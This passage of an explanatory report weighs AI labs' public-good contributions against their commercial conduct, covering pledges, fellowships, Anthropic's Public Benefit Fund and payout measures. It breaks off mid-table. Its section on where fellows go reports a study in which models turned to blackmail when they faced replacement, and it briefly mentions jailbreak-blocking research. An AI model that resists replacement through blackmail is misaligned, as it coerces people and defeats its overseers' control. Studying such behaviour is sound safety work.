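# Weighing AI labs' public-good contributions against their core commercial conduct

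## What AI labs give and what they are criticised for

AI labs are the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models. The best known include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. Besides selling their models, labs give away grants, fellowships, training, research and data, and most recently they have promised shares worth tens of billions of dollars. Critics accuse the same companies of releasing products too early, retreating from safety promises and spending heavily on politics. An assessor has to decide what to say about a lab that funds fellowships in AI safety and also releases a product that critics call unsafe.

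OpenAI's Safety Fellowship shows how hard it is to weigh a lab's contributions against its conduct. On 6 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) invited applications for the fellowship, a pilot programme for outside researchers working on the safety and alignment of advanced AI (alignment means getting a system to do what its makers and users intend). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), the news reached social media hours after Ronan Farrow reported in The New Yorker that OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment and AGI-readiness teams, both of which worked on the dangers of more powerful AI. Farrow also reported that the company had dropped safety from the list of its most significant activities in its tax filings. When OpenAI broke up the superalignment team in May 2024, it said it was spreading the work across its research groups. The timing of the fellowship looks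 bad but doesn't prove anything about OpenAI's motive, and the programme may well pay for good research even though the teams are gone.

### Five kinds of contribution

A public-good contribution is something a lab gives or releases to benefit people other than its owners and customers. These contributions fall into roughly five kinds and vary greatly in size.

Grants and share pledges are by far the labs' largest contributions by value. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, a commitment worth $112 billion at the price of its November 2026 stock market debut. Ordinary grant programmes are far smaller. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, list $200 million from Anthropic for research on AI's economic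 effects and a $1 billion commitment from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

Fellowships pay people to do research for a fixed period. The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months and pays $3,850 a week, according to *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026). Anthropic also provides about $15,000 a month for computing, which brings the cost to roughly $125,000 a fellow, not counting the mentors' time.

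Literacy and training programmes help people outside the labs understand or use AI. Anthropic's Claude Corps pays its members to work with nonprofits, and at least 400 host organisations are each to get a $10,000 grant and free Claude credits, Fortune (2026) reported. The grants alone come to at least $4 million.

It is harder to put a dollar value on open research and data. The Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks the kinds of work people use Claude for, began in February 2025 with an analysis of millions of conversations, and Anthropic (2026) has since launched a tool that lets anyone explore the data. An economist with no other data on how people use chatbots at work might value the index highly, even though it would barely show up in a table of dollars given.

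Support for outside safety research overlaps with fellowships but should be counted separately, because outsiders can in principle report faults in the funder's products. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship, for example, offers a single pilot cohort a monthly stipend, computing resources and mentorship from OpenAI staff between 14 September 2026 and 5 February 2027.

In October 2026, *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (De Vynck and Tiku, 2026), a Washington Post story that the Argentine newspaper La Nación carried in Spanish, reported that promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, totalled about $300 billion. That is more than three times the size of the Gates Foundation. eNCA's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) puts the OpenAI Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, a planned Anthropic Public Benefit Fund at around $70 billion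 and Musk's promise of one SpaceX share for every American child at about $10.5 billion. With the Anthropic founders' $112 billion, these add up to a little over $320 billion, though the valuations come from different dates.

Other counts include different donors. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe counted roughly $370 billion across the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees. The Next Web explained that paying out a tenth of that each year would mean about $37 billion in annual giving. All these totals consist overwhelmingly of shares, so they rise and fall with the market. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) valued the Anthropic fund at $100 billion by assuming the company was worth $2 trillion. Much of the money is also still a pledge, a promise to give later that may carry conditions. There have been far fewer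 disbursements, in which money or shares leave the donor's control.

### Why many people welcome the giving

The pledged money could do a great deal of good whatever the donors' motives. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writings influence many technology donors, told Pollard that this was a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. The pledges have begun to change what charities do, though most of the shares have not yet been transferred. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, has raised investment to supply many more of the phones (about $15 each) that recipients need for the transfers. Coefficient Giving, a large funder with early ties to Anthropic, raised its commitment to the grantmaker GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026, partly because it expected more money to follow.

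John D. Rockefeller's oil fortune built universities and paid for medical research and public health campaigns around the world, while the railroad magnate Cornelius Vanderbilt gave comparatively little. Someone who thinks AI companies will make their founders rich regardless can reasonably prefer that those founders give as Rockefeller did. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, expects AI donors to act with more urgency than earlier donors because they see both great danger and great promise in the technology, but also thinks few technology executives have ever managed to give away most of their wealth.

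Anthropic's and Elon Musk's philanthropic plans have drawn several criticisms. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed Anthropic's announcement at a time when some billionaires play down philanthropy, but told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that it was too abstract to get excited about yet. Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University worries that nonprofits will adapt their programmes to the new donors' interests and leave other causes short. The AI researcher Gary Marcus accused Anthropic of "playing games" to win public favour while keeping control. In Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026), Ray Madoff of Boston College Law School made a similar point about Musk, saying that if he gives the shares through a charitable vehicle, he could save about $7 billion in tax, while each child gets stock worth about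 $150.

### Core commercial conduct and the complaints about it

Core commercial conduct is what a lab does to build, release, sell and defend its products. This includes the safeguards it puts on a model, when it releases the model and the lobbying it pays for. Four complaints from 2025 and 2026 illustrate the range, and the company involved has answered each one.

The most serious criticisms come from wrongful-death suits over chatbots. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that OpenAI had cut months of safety testing to a week so it could release the model before a Google launch. In a November 2025 filing, OpenAI denied that its product had caused the death. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its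 terms of use, which forbid users to bypass its safeguards. Seven more suits against the company followed that month in California, four of them over suicides. In January 2026 Character.AI, which makes role-playing chatbots, and Google agreed to settle with several families who had brought similar claims. The settlements don't establish fault, and the complaints give only one side's account. But the suits concern specific people and conversations, so they are easier to investigate than most complaints about AI risk.

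Pledges to pause differ in that they concern a harm that may never happen. Several labs had promised to stop developing a model if it reached a specified level of danger before adequate protections were ready. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated such commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers called the changes "moving the goalposts", and their finding appeared in the institute's AI Safety Index, which grades the companies.

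The labs mainly defend themselves by pointing to competition. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it argued that the world could be less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. That may be right, but the labs could have foreseen this problem just as well when they made their promises, and an assessor can fairly ask why they made them in that form. Several of the reviewers are prominent advocates with strong views on AI risk, so a sceptical reader may discount their grades, but anyone can compare the text of the old and new policies.

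Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the copyright complaint, in which authors sued it for downloading their books from pirate libraries. Anthropic pointed out that the judge had found training on the books to be fair use, but the same judge had refused to excuse the pirated copies. The remaining complaint, about OpenAI's dissolved safety teams, is the hardest to assess from outside, because a company can continue the work after closing a team or underfund a team it keeps.

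### Three assessors with different jobs

An evaluator comparing AI labs needs to ask the same questions about each one and choose a rule for combining the answers before knowing which labs it will favour. If OpenAI's fellowship earns credit, a similar fellowship at Google must earn the same. A lab that publishes a lot about itself should not look worse merely because it has given critics more material. The evaluator also has to decide whether fellowships and product safeguards belong in one score at all.

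A journalist covering OpenAI can report the fellowship, the closed teams and the fact that news of the fellowship and the New Yorker investigation came out hours apart, and should ask the company about all three. Writing that OpenAI created the fellowship to bury the investigation would require different evidence, such as an internal message or a planning date. Fairness requires a story about a lawsuit to mention philanthropy only when the gift is relevant to the story's subject.

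Regulators have the narrowest job, because they apply law. The number of researchers a lab has funded does not affect whether its chatbot lacked a safeguard that a statute requires. Generosity can matter only where the law makes it relevant, for instance in setting a penalty. Hypocrisy is not an offence, though a false statement to customers or investors about a safety programme might be.

### Where the line is contested

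All three need to know whether an activity counts as a public-good contribution or as commercial conduct, and labs have an interest in the answer. Safety research is the usual example of an activity that is hard to classify. A hospital will not buy a model that leaks patient records, and a lab that sells to the public has to stop its model from helping people build weapons. This work protects people who never pay the lab, but it also helps make the product fit for sale. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) acknowledges this overlap, saying that the company keeps its safety research, its applied biomedical research and its discounts for nonprofits in-house because they have "both a public benefit component and for-profit value".

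A workable test is whether the lab would have needed to do the work anyway to sell its product, and whether outsiders can use the result. A safeguard that runs only inside Claude is core commercial conduct, and good conduct if it works, while a published method that a rival or a university can apply is a contribution, at least in part. Parts of a single programme can also fall on different sides of the test. The engineering school USC Viterbi (2026) told its students that the Anthropic Fellows Program has tracks in AI safety, AI security, and economics and policy, but also in reinforcement learning and in "ML Systems & Performance". Reinforcement learning is a standard way of making models more capable, and performance work makes them faster and cheaper to run. Without knowing how many fellows join each track, there is no basis for counting the whole programme as safety philanthropy.

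Gifts of products or services instead of money raise the same doubt. Anthropic offers researchers on rare genetic diseases up to $50,000 in Claude credits over six months. The credits probably cost the company less than their face value, and they get researchers used to working with Claude, though the research they support may be excellent.

Anthropic's donations to Public First Action are the most disputed case. Public First Action is a bipartisan advocacy group organised under section 501(c)(4) of the US tax code, which covers social welfare organisations. Such groups may lobby freely and take some part in elections, generally without naming their donors. Anthropic gave the group $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July (Anthropic, 2026). The group supports transparency rules for the most powerful models, export controls on AI chips, and regulation aimed at AI-enabled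 biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also opposes federal pre-emption of state AI laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards.

The company makes a serious case that the gift serves the public. It says these policies would bring more scrutiny of firms like itself, that the transparency rules should spare smaller developers, and that "vast resources" had already gone to groups on the other side. It also barred the recipient from using either donation to influence any candidate's election.

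One criticism is that Public First Action is associated with Public First, a network of super PACs (committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) to which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that Public First and its rival Leading the Future, which was funded by OpenAI's president and investors in OpenAI, together put $50.7 million into the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose one congressional candidate in New York. The $40 million for public education is barred from election use, but it can free other donors' money for campaigns. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic among the AI donors who have together given over $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups. Anthropic also has a commercial interest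 in the policies, since export controls, and the curbs on copying American models that it also favours, would hold back its Chinese competitors.

The donation is core commercial conduct under the definition used here, which includes lobbying, because it pays for an effort to shape the rules under which the donor sells its product. Anthropic draws a similar line by ruling out lobbying and political giving with the shares in its Public Benefit Fund. This classification does not make the donation bad conduct. An assessor who thinks the labs need stricter rules can mark Anthropic up for paying to promote them, and can mark down the backers of Leading the Future if their money works against such rules. But the assessor should not count the $40 million as a gift alongside the fellowships and research grants.

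## Checking what was actually given

After deciding that something is a public-good contribution, an assessor needs to find out how much of it has reached anyone. A gift goes through up to five stages: the donor announces it, takes on a legal duty to give it, moves it into a separate entity, and pays it to someone outside the donor's control, who then spends it. A small cash grant can complete this process in a month, while a pledge of shares may take decades. People who disagree about how generous a lab has been are often quoting figures from different stages.

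| Stage | What has happened | Document that proves it |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged | The donor has said that it will give | Announcement or interview |
| Legally committed | The donor would break a binding agreement by not giving | Signed grant agreement, or a securities filing that describes one |
| Transferred | The money or shares sit in a separate entity, which the donor may still own | Securities filing, or the entity's own accounts |
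| Disbursed | The money or shares have left the donor's control | The donor charity's tax return, or the recipient's confirmation |
| Spent | The recipient has used the money | The grantee's accounts and reports |

These documents deserve different amounts of trust. A company can reword a blog post whenever it likes. A registration statement, or S-1, which a US company files before it first sells shares to the public, is better evidence because investors can sue over a material misstatement in it. But the government doesn't vouch for its contents, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. A company's accounts also help, because under US accounting rules a donor normally records an unconditional promise as an expense when it makes the promise. A big promise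 that never appears in the accounts is therefore probably conditional or not binding.

American charities report the grants they pay on Form 990, a tax return that anyone can read and that names the larger domestic recipients. But a charity whose financial year ends in December has until the following May to file and can extend that to November, so a grant paid in January 2026 might not show up until late 2027. Until then, the quickest check is to ask the recipient.

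Many technology donors give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that let the donor recommend later grants. The donor can't take the money back, so it counts as disbursed, but no law requires the account to pay out anything in a given year. An assessor who counts both the payment into the account and a later grant from it to a food bank counts the same dollars twice.

### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

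When Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund on 18 October 2026, it said that 5% of its shares would be "committed today", subject to stockholder approval. It filed its S-1 eight days later. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compares the two documents and quotes the relevant passages. Token Runner is a small site that discloses that it uses Claude to build its pages.

By the time of the filing, Anthropic had "contributed 846,840,960 shares of our Class N common stock" to Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, LLC. That was 5% of its fully diluted shares on 30 June 2026, a count that includes options and other rights to future shares. Token Runner found no mention of a stockholder vote in the S-1. Stockholders may well have approved the plan in the week between the two documents, but an assessor should ask Anthropic for the date of approval.

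By the definitions used here, Anthropic has therefore made a transfer but no disbursement, and it still controls the shares. The limited liability company (LLC) that holds them is a wholly owned subsidiary. Until Anthropic's board approves a governance structure for the fund, the board decides what to distribute and to whom. The terms allow the fund to sell the shares as well as donate them. The shares are legally outstanding, but Anthropic does not treat them as outstanding in its accounts while its subsidiary holds them.

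Class N shares have the same economic rights as publicly traded Class A shares, and they generally convert to Class A when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A charity that received some could therefore expect to sell them at the market price. But Class N shares carry no vote, so the fund gives nobody new a say in how Anthropic behaves.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can generally elect a majority of the company's directors, which will reassure some readers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, was less reassured because, on his reading, the founders will largely run the company through a special class of share with 50.1% of the ordinary vote, and they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

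The board can also choose to enlarge the fund. Each time Anthropic's share price rises 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the offer price of $83, the board may add up to another 2% of the company. The milestones are $124.50, about $187 and about $280. The shares must close above the milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and their average price over the ten days before the new issue must also be above it. Trading began on 19 November 2026, so the first addition could hardly come before the spring of 2027. Token Runner calculates that three additions at the maximum would take the fund to roughly 11% of the company.

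Press reports misstated this condition within a day. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, wrote that the extra shares depended on "unspecified revenue targets", but Anthropic had tied them to the company's value. A company's revenue can rise without its value changing, so the two conditions could lead to gifts of very different sizes.

### One pledge, several headline values

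Anthropic promised a number of shares rather than a dollar amount, so anyone who wanted a dollar figure before the listing had to assume a value for the whole company and take 5% of it.

Two articles published on 20 October gave different values for Anthropic's promise of 5% of its equity. *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), from a machine-run news site, applied 5% to the valuation from the last private funding round and got $48.25 billion. This matches 5% of the $965 billion valuation used in *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026), a June research note by the data firm PitchBook. *Anthropic (ANTH.PVT) Pledges 5% Equity To Public Benefit* (Prior, 2026) started from a rumoured stock market value of $2.2 trillion and reported roughly $100 billion, although 5% of that valuation is $110 billion.

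The S-1 makes a better calculation possible, because it gives the share count:

846,840,960 shares × $83 = about $70.3 billion

| Basis for the value | Company value or share price | Value of the fund's shares |
|---|---|---|
| Last private valuation | $965 billion | $48 billion |
| Offer price, 18 November 2026 | $83 | $70.3 billion |
| Market close, 23 November 2026 | $87.64 | $74.2 billion |
| Market price, 4 December 2026 | about $120 | about $102 billion |
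| Rumoured valuation, October 2026 | $2.2 trillion | $110 billion |

The December row uses Fortune's report that the shares were then about 45% above the offer price. So the $100 billion headline figure looked too high in November but was about right two weeks later. It could be wrong again by the time the fund sells any shares. An assessor should record the number of shares first, then a dollar value with the date and share price used to calculate it.

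The fund's stake has shrunk from 5% to around 4.7% because Anthropic's share count has grown since 30 June, partly through the offering itself. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so 5% would be worth $75 billion rather than $70.3 billion.

### What is new in the "roughly 20%"

Anthropic also said that roughly 20% of its shares would go to the public good. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reported that this total combines the new fund with promises the founders and employees had already made, so only the 5% was new in October. Anthropic didn't break down the other 15%, but later figures allow a rough estimate of the split.

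At the offer price, the co-founders' $112 billion pledge comes to about 1.35 billion shares, or 8% of the June count. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate for the employees: about $23 billion in pledged stock, which would draw roughly $53 billion in matching shares from the company at a price of $95. Together these are about 800 million shares, or 4.7%. Adding the new fund brings the total to just under 18%, which is close enough to Anthropic's figure given how rough the employee estimate is.

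The parts differ more in firmness than in size. The S-1 describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that are not legally binding. The founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. They also can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the 18 November prospectus, though some may become available after about six months. But Pollard reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had said a co-founder would donate within weeks to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children.

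News reports have sometimes described the founders as promising to give away 80% of their wealth, but Anthropic's wording is 80% of their equity holdings, meaning their shares in the company. The difference is small today for people whose fortune is nearly all Anthropic stock, but it could grow as they sell shares and invest elsewhere.

The employee programme is the best documented. About half of Anthropic's staff take part, and the company matches the shares they pledge, three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer staff. Token Runner quotes a 2025 expense of $541 million for the match, about 4% of Anthropic's operating expenses that year. An expense of that size in a securities filing is much stronger evidence than an announcement. But it doesn't show how much has reached working charities, since employees can leave gifts in donor-advised funds, and many can't sell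 or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

The largest of the three promises is also the easiest to withdraw. Adding it to the fund and the employee gifts without labeling it as a statement of intent would count it as money already transferred.

### What Anthropic has paid, and why it chose an LLC

As of late November 2026, Anthropic had not announced when it would distribute money from the Public Benefit Fund, though it has been making other gifts. That month it pledged $50 million, through 2027, to a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation for Bay Area nonprofits. The first $500,000, or 1% of the pledge, went to the SF-Marin Food Bank, the charity GLIDE, the Interfaith Winter Shelter and a toy programme run by the firefighters' union. A company spokesperson confirmed that this money did not come from the Public Benefit Fund. The $500,000 is the clearest recent disbursement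 on Anthropic's record, and the recipients can confirm it.

Anthropic says it chose an LLC over a charity "to give adjustability between different forms of giving". It wants to make large donations to ordinary nonprofits and also to pay particular groups of people directly, such as workers displaced by AI. That is a real advantage. Brian Mittendorf, chair of accounting at Ohio State University, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that an LLC could make payments to individuals that a charity could not. Anthropic also gives up an early tax deduction, because it can claim one only once the shares reach a public charity. A company interested mainly in the tax saving would probably have chosen another form.

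The structure makes the fund harder for outsiders to check. A private foundation must distribute at least 5% of its endowment each year, which would be about $3.5 billion on $70.3 billion, but an LLC has no such minimum and has to disclose much less. A fund inside a company also doesn't file a charity's public return. Anthropic promised in the announcement never to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, but Token Runner did not find that promise in the S-1. Mittendorf called the arrangement "more of an intention to do things in the future". That seems a little harsh now that Anthropic has moved the shares, but it still describes the giving fairly.

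Anthropic has said it will publish the fund's governance in the coming months. An assessor should look for a minimum annual payout, a published list of grants, and limits on the board's power to take shares back or sell them for the company's own use. If a binding document included terms like those, the fund would deserve nearly as much credit as a foundation of the same size.

### The OpenAI Foundation

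The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that controls OpenAI, whereas Anthropic's fund is a subsidiary of Anthropic. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, on terms that two state attorneys general had negotiated, the foundation received a 26% stake then worth about $130 billion. A charity already owns these shares, so OpenAI's other investors can't simply take them back. But the stake also replaced rights the nonprofit previously held over the company, so not all of the $130 billion is a new gift from OpenAI.

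At the restructuring, OpenAI announced that the foundation would commit $25 billion to health and curing diseases, and to technical work to make society more resilient to AI. It set no deadline. The sum is about 19% of what the foundation's stake was worth at the time, and most of it would presumably have to come from share sales. In 2026 the foundation committed $1 billion while it built up its grantmaking.

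The grants it has announced are much smaller. In December 2025 the foundation named 208 nonprofits that were to share $40.5 million from its People-First AI Fund. That equals 0.03% of the value of its stake. The annual payout rate is simple to work out:

payout rate = grants paid in the year ÷ value of assets

If the foundation paid out the entire $1 billion within twelve months, it would be distributing just under 0.8% of a stake valued at $130 billion. If the stake is now worth more, the rate is lower. A private foundation must distribute 5% each year, which would be $6.5 billion on the same assets. Whether that rule applies to the OpenAI Foundation depends on how the tax authorities classify it, since many charities are exempt. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion commitment would take 25 years to complete.

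To compare grants with assets for 2024, an assessor should use the grants paid figure on the nonprofit's Form 990 but not the $130 billion stake, which the nonprofit did not yet own. Its 2025 return covers People-First grant money only if it was paid before the end of December. The 2026 return will not be due until 2027, so any total for this year has to come from the foundation's statements or from its grantees. The return may also list the OpenAI shares at an accounting value far below their market price, which would make the payout rate look higher than it is.

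The OpenAI Foundation's home page lists three programmes (life sciences, AI resilience, and civil society) and recent work on health data and on weather and crop forecasting for small farmers. It doesn't give a running total of grants paid. Readers could answer most of these questions quickly if the foundation published each grant's date, amount and recipient on one page.

The foundation has decent reasons for a slow start. It was still recruiting staff in August 2026. Its wealth is mostly shares in OpenAI, which are hard to sell quickly because the company has not yet listed on a stock market. Paying out $6.5 billion a year through a new organisation might also waste a good deal of it. These reasons will carry less weight after OpenAI lists, which it plans to do in 2027.

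### Gifts of credits and subscriptions

Labs also give away access to their models, and this in-kind gift has at least three possible values. The list price is what a paying customer would pay. The cost of serving is what the lab spends on computing, electricity and support to provide the access. The value to the recipient is the most they would have paid for it. Companies have an obvious reason to publicise the list price.

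The following figures are invented, but the method would work with real ones. Suppose a lab gives a university $50,000 in credits, the university uses 60% of them before they expire, and the lab spends 40 cents on serving each dollar of sales:

$50,000 × 0.60 × 0.40 = $12,000

The lab has given up about $12,000, not $50,000. If the university would have bought only $10,000 of access with its own money, it has saved $10,000 and received extra use that it valued below the list price. An assessor should use the $12,000 to measure the lab's generosity, but should start from what the university did with the credits to measure the benefit.

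A listed company's accounts provide a rough figure for the 40 cents, because they include the cost of revenue. That figure is an average, so the cost of serving one extra user could be well below it when the lab has idle machines. When capacity is short, a free user may displace a paying one, and the cost to the lab approaches the list price. Anthropic may have been short of capacity in 2026. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter.

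Anthropic has offered 10,000 scientists access to Claude, with standard seats free and premium seats at $15 a month for up to a year. Some laboratories will presumably pay full price after that year, so an assessor might treat part of the cost of the offer as marketing. The research that the scientists do with Claude in the meantime still counts as a public benefit.

Programmes that mix cash and credits are harder to value. Anthropic pledged $150 million to Claude Corps, but the cash grants to host organisations come to only about $4 million, under 3% of the total. The rest includes free credits and the members' pay, which they receive as money. Before using the $150 million figure, an assessor should ask Anthropic how much of it is credits and what price it assigned them.

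### Setting a gift against the size of the company

Anthropic's contributions are small relative to its revenue, which was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo, or about $185 million a day. Its $200 million commitment to studying and addressing AI's economic effects equals about 26 hours of revenue. The $50 million for the Bay Area equals six and a half hours, and the $500,000 that has reached charities there equals about four minutes.

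Comparisons like these can mislead if the periods don't match. A commitment that runs for several years should be compared with revenue over the same years. Dividing the Public Benefit Fund's $70 billion by a quarter's sales also makes little sense, because the fund is wealth held at one point in time, while revenue is earned over a period. The fund's share of the company, about 4.7%, is a better measure of its size. Once the fund makes yearly payouts, they can be compared with yearly revenue.

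Profit is currently a poor measure for judging the size of AI labs' gifts. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, so a gift equal to a fifth of its second-quarter profit couldn't be expressed as a share of profit one quarter later. Cash is also hard to interpret. Every cash gift so far looks tiny next to the $131 billion that Mowshowitz counted on hand before the offering, but Anthropic has also committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing.

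The right comparison depends on what the assessor wants to know. Revenue roughly indicates how generous a lab is for its size. For a safety research grant, the lab's own research spending is a better comparison, because it indicates how much outside scrutiny the lab is funding relative to the technology under scrutiny. The $5 billion for short-term computing, whatever mix of research and customer service it paid for, was 25 times the economic research commitment. If the assessor suspects that a programme exists for publicity, advertising spending is a useful comparison. If a lab spends $2 million on a literacy course and $6 million on promoting it, most of the $8 million should be counted as marketing.

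### A Google DeepMind fund with a third-party source

Assessors' tables can contain the same errors as headlines. The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index lists a Google DeepMind safety research fund of $5 million to $15 million a year, citing a third-party website rather than a Google document.

That is weak support for a dollar figure. The top of the range is three times the bottom, which suggests somebody made an estimate instead of adding up grants. The entry also doesn't specify whether the amount is a budget or money researchers have received. The fund may still exist, since large companies often support academics through many small awards and never publish a total.

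Google itself has announced at least one safety research fund. In October 2023 it joined Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in creating the AI Safety Fund, which began with more than $10 million from the four companies and several philanthropic donors. The amount falls within the index's range, but it was shared initial funding, not an annual budget from Google DeepMind. If the third-party site's entry refers to this fund, it credits Google with other donors' money. If Google DeepMind runs a separate programme, it could confirm this with a call for proposals and a list of awards.

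Until then, the assessor should list this in the table as a reported fund with an unconfirmed amount, and ask Google DeepMind for the annual total before giving any credit that depends on the fund's size. The assessor should apply the same standard to labs they like.

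## Estimating what a contribution changed

A grant can reach its recipient in full and still change very little. If a university would have paid for the same research from its own budget, the lab's money has only freed the university to spend elsewhere. Evaluators use the word additionality for the part of a result that would not have happened without the contribution:

additionality = result with the contribution − result without it

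An assessor can observe what happened after a contribution but has to estimate what would have happened without it. Labs rarely publish such an estimate, so most of their impact figures are just counts of participants.

### A worked example with 100 fellows

In an example with invented numbers, a lab funds 100 fellows to work on AI safety and announces that it has added 100 researchers to the field.

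Suppose 40 of the 100 fellows would have done similar research anyway, on a scholarship or another funder's grant, and the fellowship brought in the other 60. Suppose also that a fifth of each group later joins the lab's product teams. Safety research then loses 12 of the 60 newcomers. It also loses 8 of the other 40, who would have stayed if the fellowship had never introduced them to the lab. Finally, another donor paid a quarter of the cost and deserves a quarter of the credit.

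| Correction (invented numbers) | Change | Researchers credited |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows funded | | 100 |
| Would have done similar research anyway | −40 | 60 |
| Newcomers who later join product teams | −12 | 48 |
| Existing safety researchers drawn into product teams | −8 | 40 |
| Another donor's quarter of the credit | −10 | 30 |

Anthropic's programme costs roughly $125,000 a fellow. At that rate, the 100 places cost $12.5 million, or $312,500 for each of the 40 researchers the field gained, which is two and a half times the cost per fellow. The second donor's quarter share doesn't change this figure, because it reduces the lab's spending and credit in the same proportion.

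The first correction matters most and is the hardest to estimate. The field gains only 10 people if 70 of the 80 fellows would have done the research anyway, but it gains 70 if only 10 would have. An assessor who can't narrow the estimate should publish the range.

The example is crude in other ways. If someone would have entered the field a year later without the fellowship, the fellowship added one year of research, not a whole career. The example also omits the research that the product recruits did as fellows, and it counts product jobs as having no public value, even when an engineer builds a good safeguard.

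The best evidence of what a fellowship changed comes from applicants who narrowly missed a place. A lab with 60 acceptable finalists for 30 places could choose fellows by lottery, then follow both the fellows and the other finalists for a few years. Without a lottery, it could compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off. Asking fellows what they would otherwise have done is cheaper but less reliable, since people tend to think well of a programme that paid them.

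### Where fellows go next

Anthropic launched its Fellows Program as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. It reports that more than 200 people have now taken part and that over 65% have published work from their fellowship. Anthropic's researchers pitch project ideas, and fellows choose from these and help shape them, so the company largely sets the research agenda.

Much of the output is useful to outsiders. Fellows released a tool that traces some of the internal steps a model takes to reach an answer. Others tested 16 models in simulated companies and found that models from several labs resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. Anthropic would have had a commercial reason to pay for some of the other projects. One fellow developed a method that can block new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) after only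 a handful of attacks, and the company used it in the protections it requires for its riskier models. The work is valuable, but Anthropic would have needed something like it to sell those models.

Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined Anthropic full-time to work on AI safety. In a job posting for the programme, Anthropic asks for people interested in such a role and says over 40% of earlier fellows received an offer. The fellowship is therefore partly a way to assess job candidates, and some of its cost is recruitment spending. Anthropic says it has helped many more fellows into safety jobs elsewhere, but gives no number. It also doesn't report how many went into product work, which an assessor would need to know for the second and third corrections in the example.

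People who think the most useful safety work happens inside the labs will count the 35% as a gain, while those who want more independent critics will count at least some of these hires as a loss. The programme's openness to newcomers is easier to count as a benefit. It requires no doctorate or earlier publications, and it has taken physicists and mathematicians who might otherwise never have entered the field.

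MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, is an independent nonprofit that trains safety researchers in Berkeley and London. It groups them into streams led by one or more mentors, some of whom work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. In these streams the lab mainly contributes its employees' time, while philanthropic funders have paid most of the programme's costs. A lab that lists its MATS mentoring as a contribution should get credit for the supervision, not for the whole programme.

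Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, looked up its alumni in 2025 and found public profiles for 242 of the 292 who had finished before that year. About 80% were working on AI safety and 10% on AI capabilities, though he estimated that only about six were doing capabilities work at a leading AI company. Of those in safety, roughly a third worked at nonprofits and a little over a quarter at companies. These figures are more detailed than Anthropic's, and they make it look unlikely that large numbers of alumni were diverted into product teams. But MATS selects people who already want to work on safety, so many of the 80% might have ended up in the field without the program. The figures also don't separate alumni who had mentors from AI labs from the rest.

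### Claude Corps

Claude Corps aims to place 1,000 people early in their careers with American nonprofits for a year each, to help those organisations use AI. The fellows earn $85,000 plus benefits, according to Anthropic, and their employer is CodePath, a nonprofit that teaches computer science to college students. Their salaries and the grants to hosts allow a rough breakdown of the $150 million pledge:

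| Item | Calculation | Amount | Share of $150 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows' salaries | 1,000 × $85,000 | $85 million | 57% |
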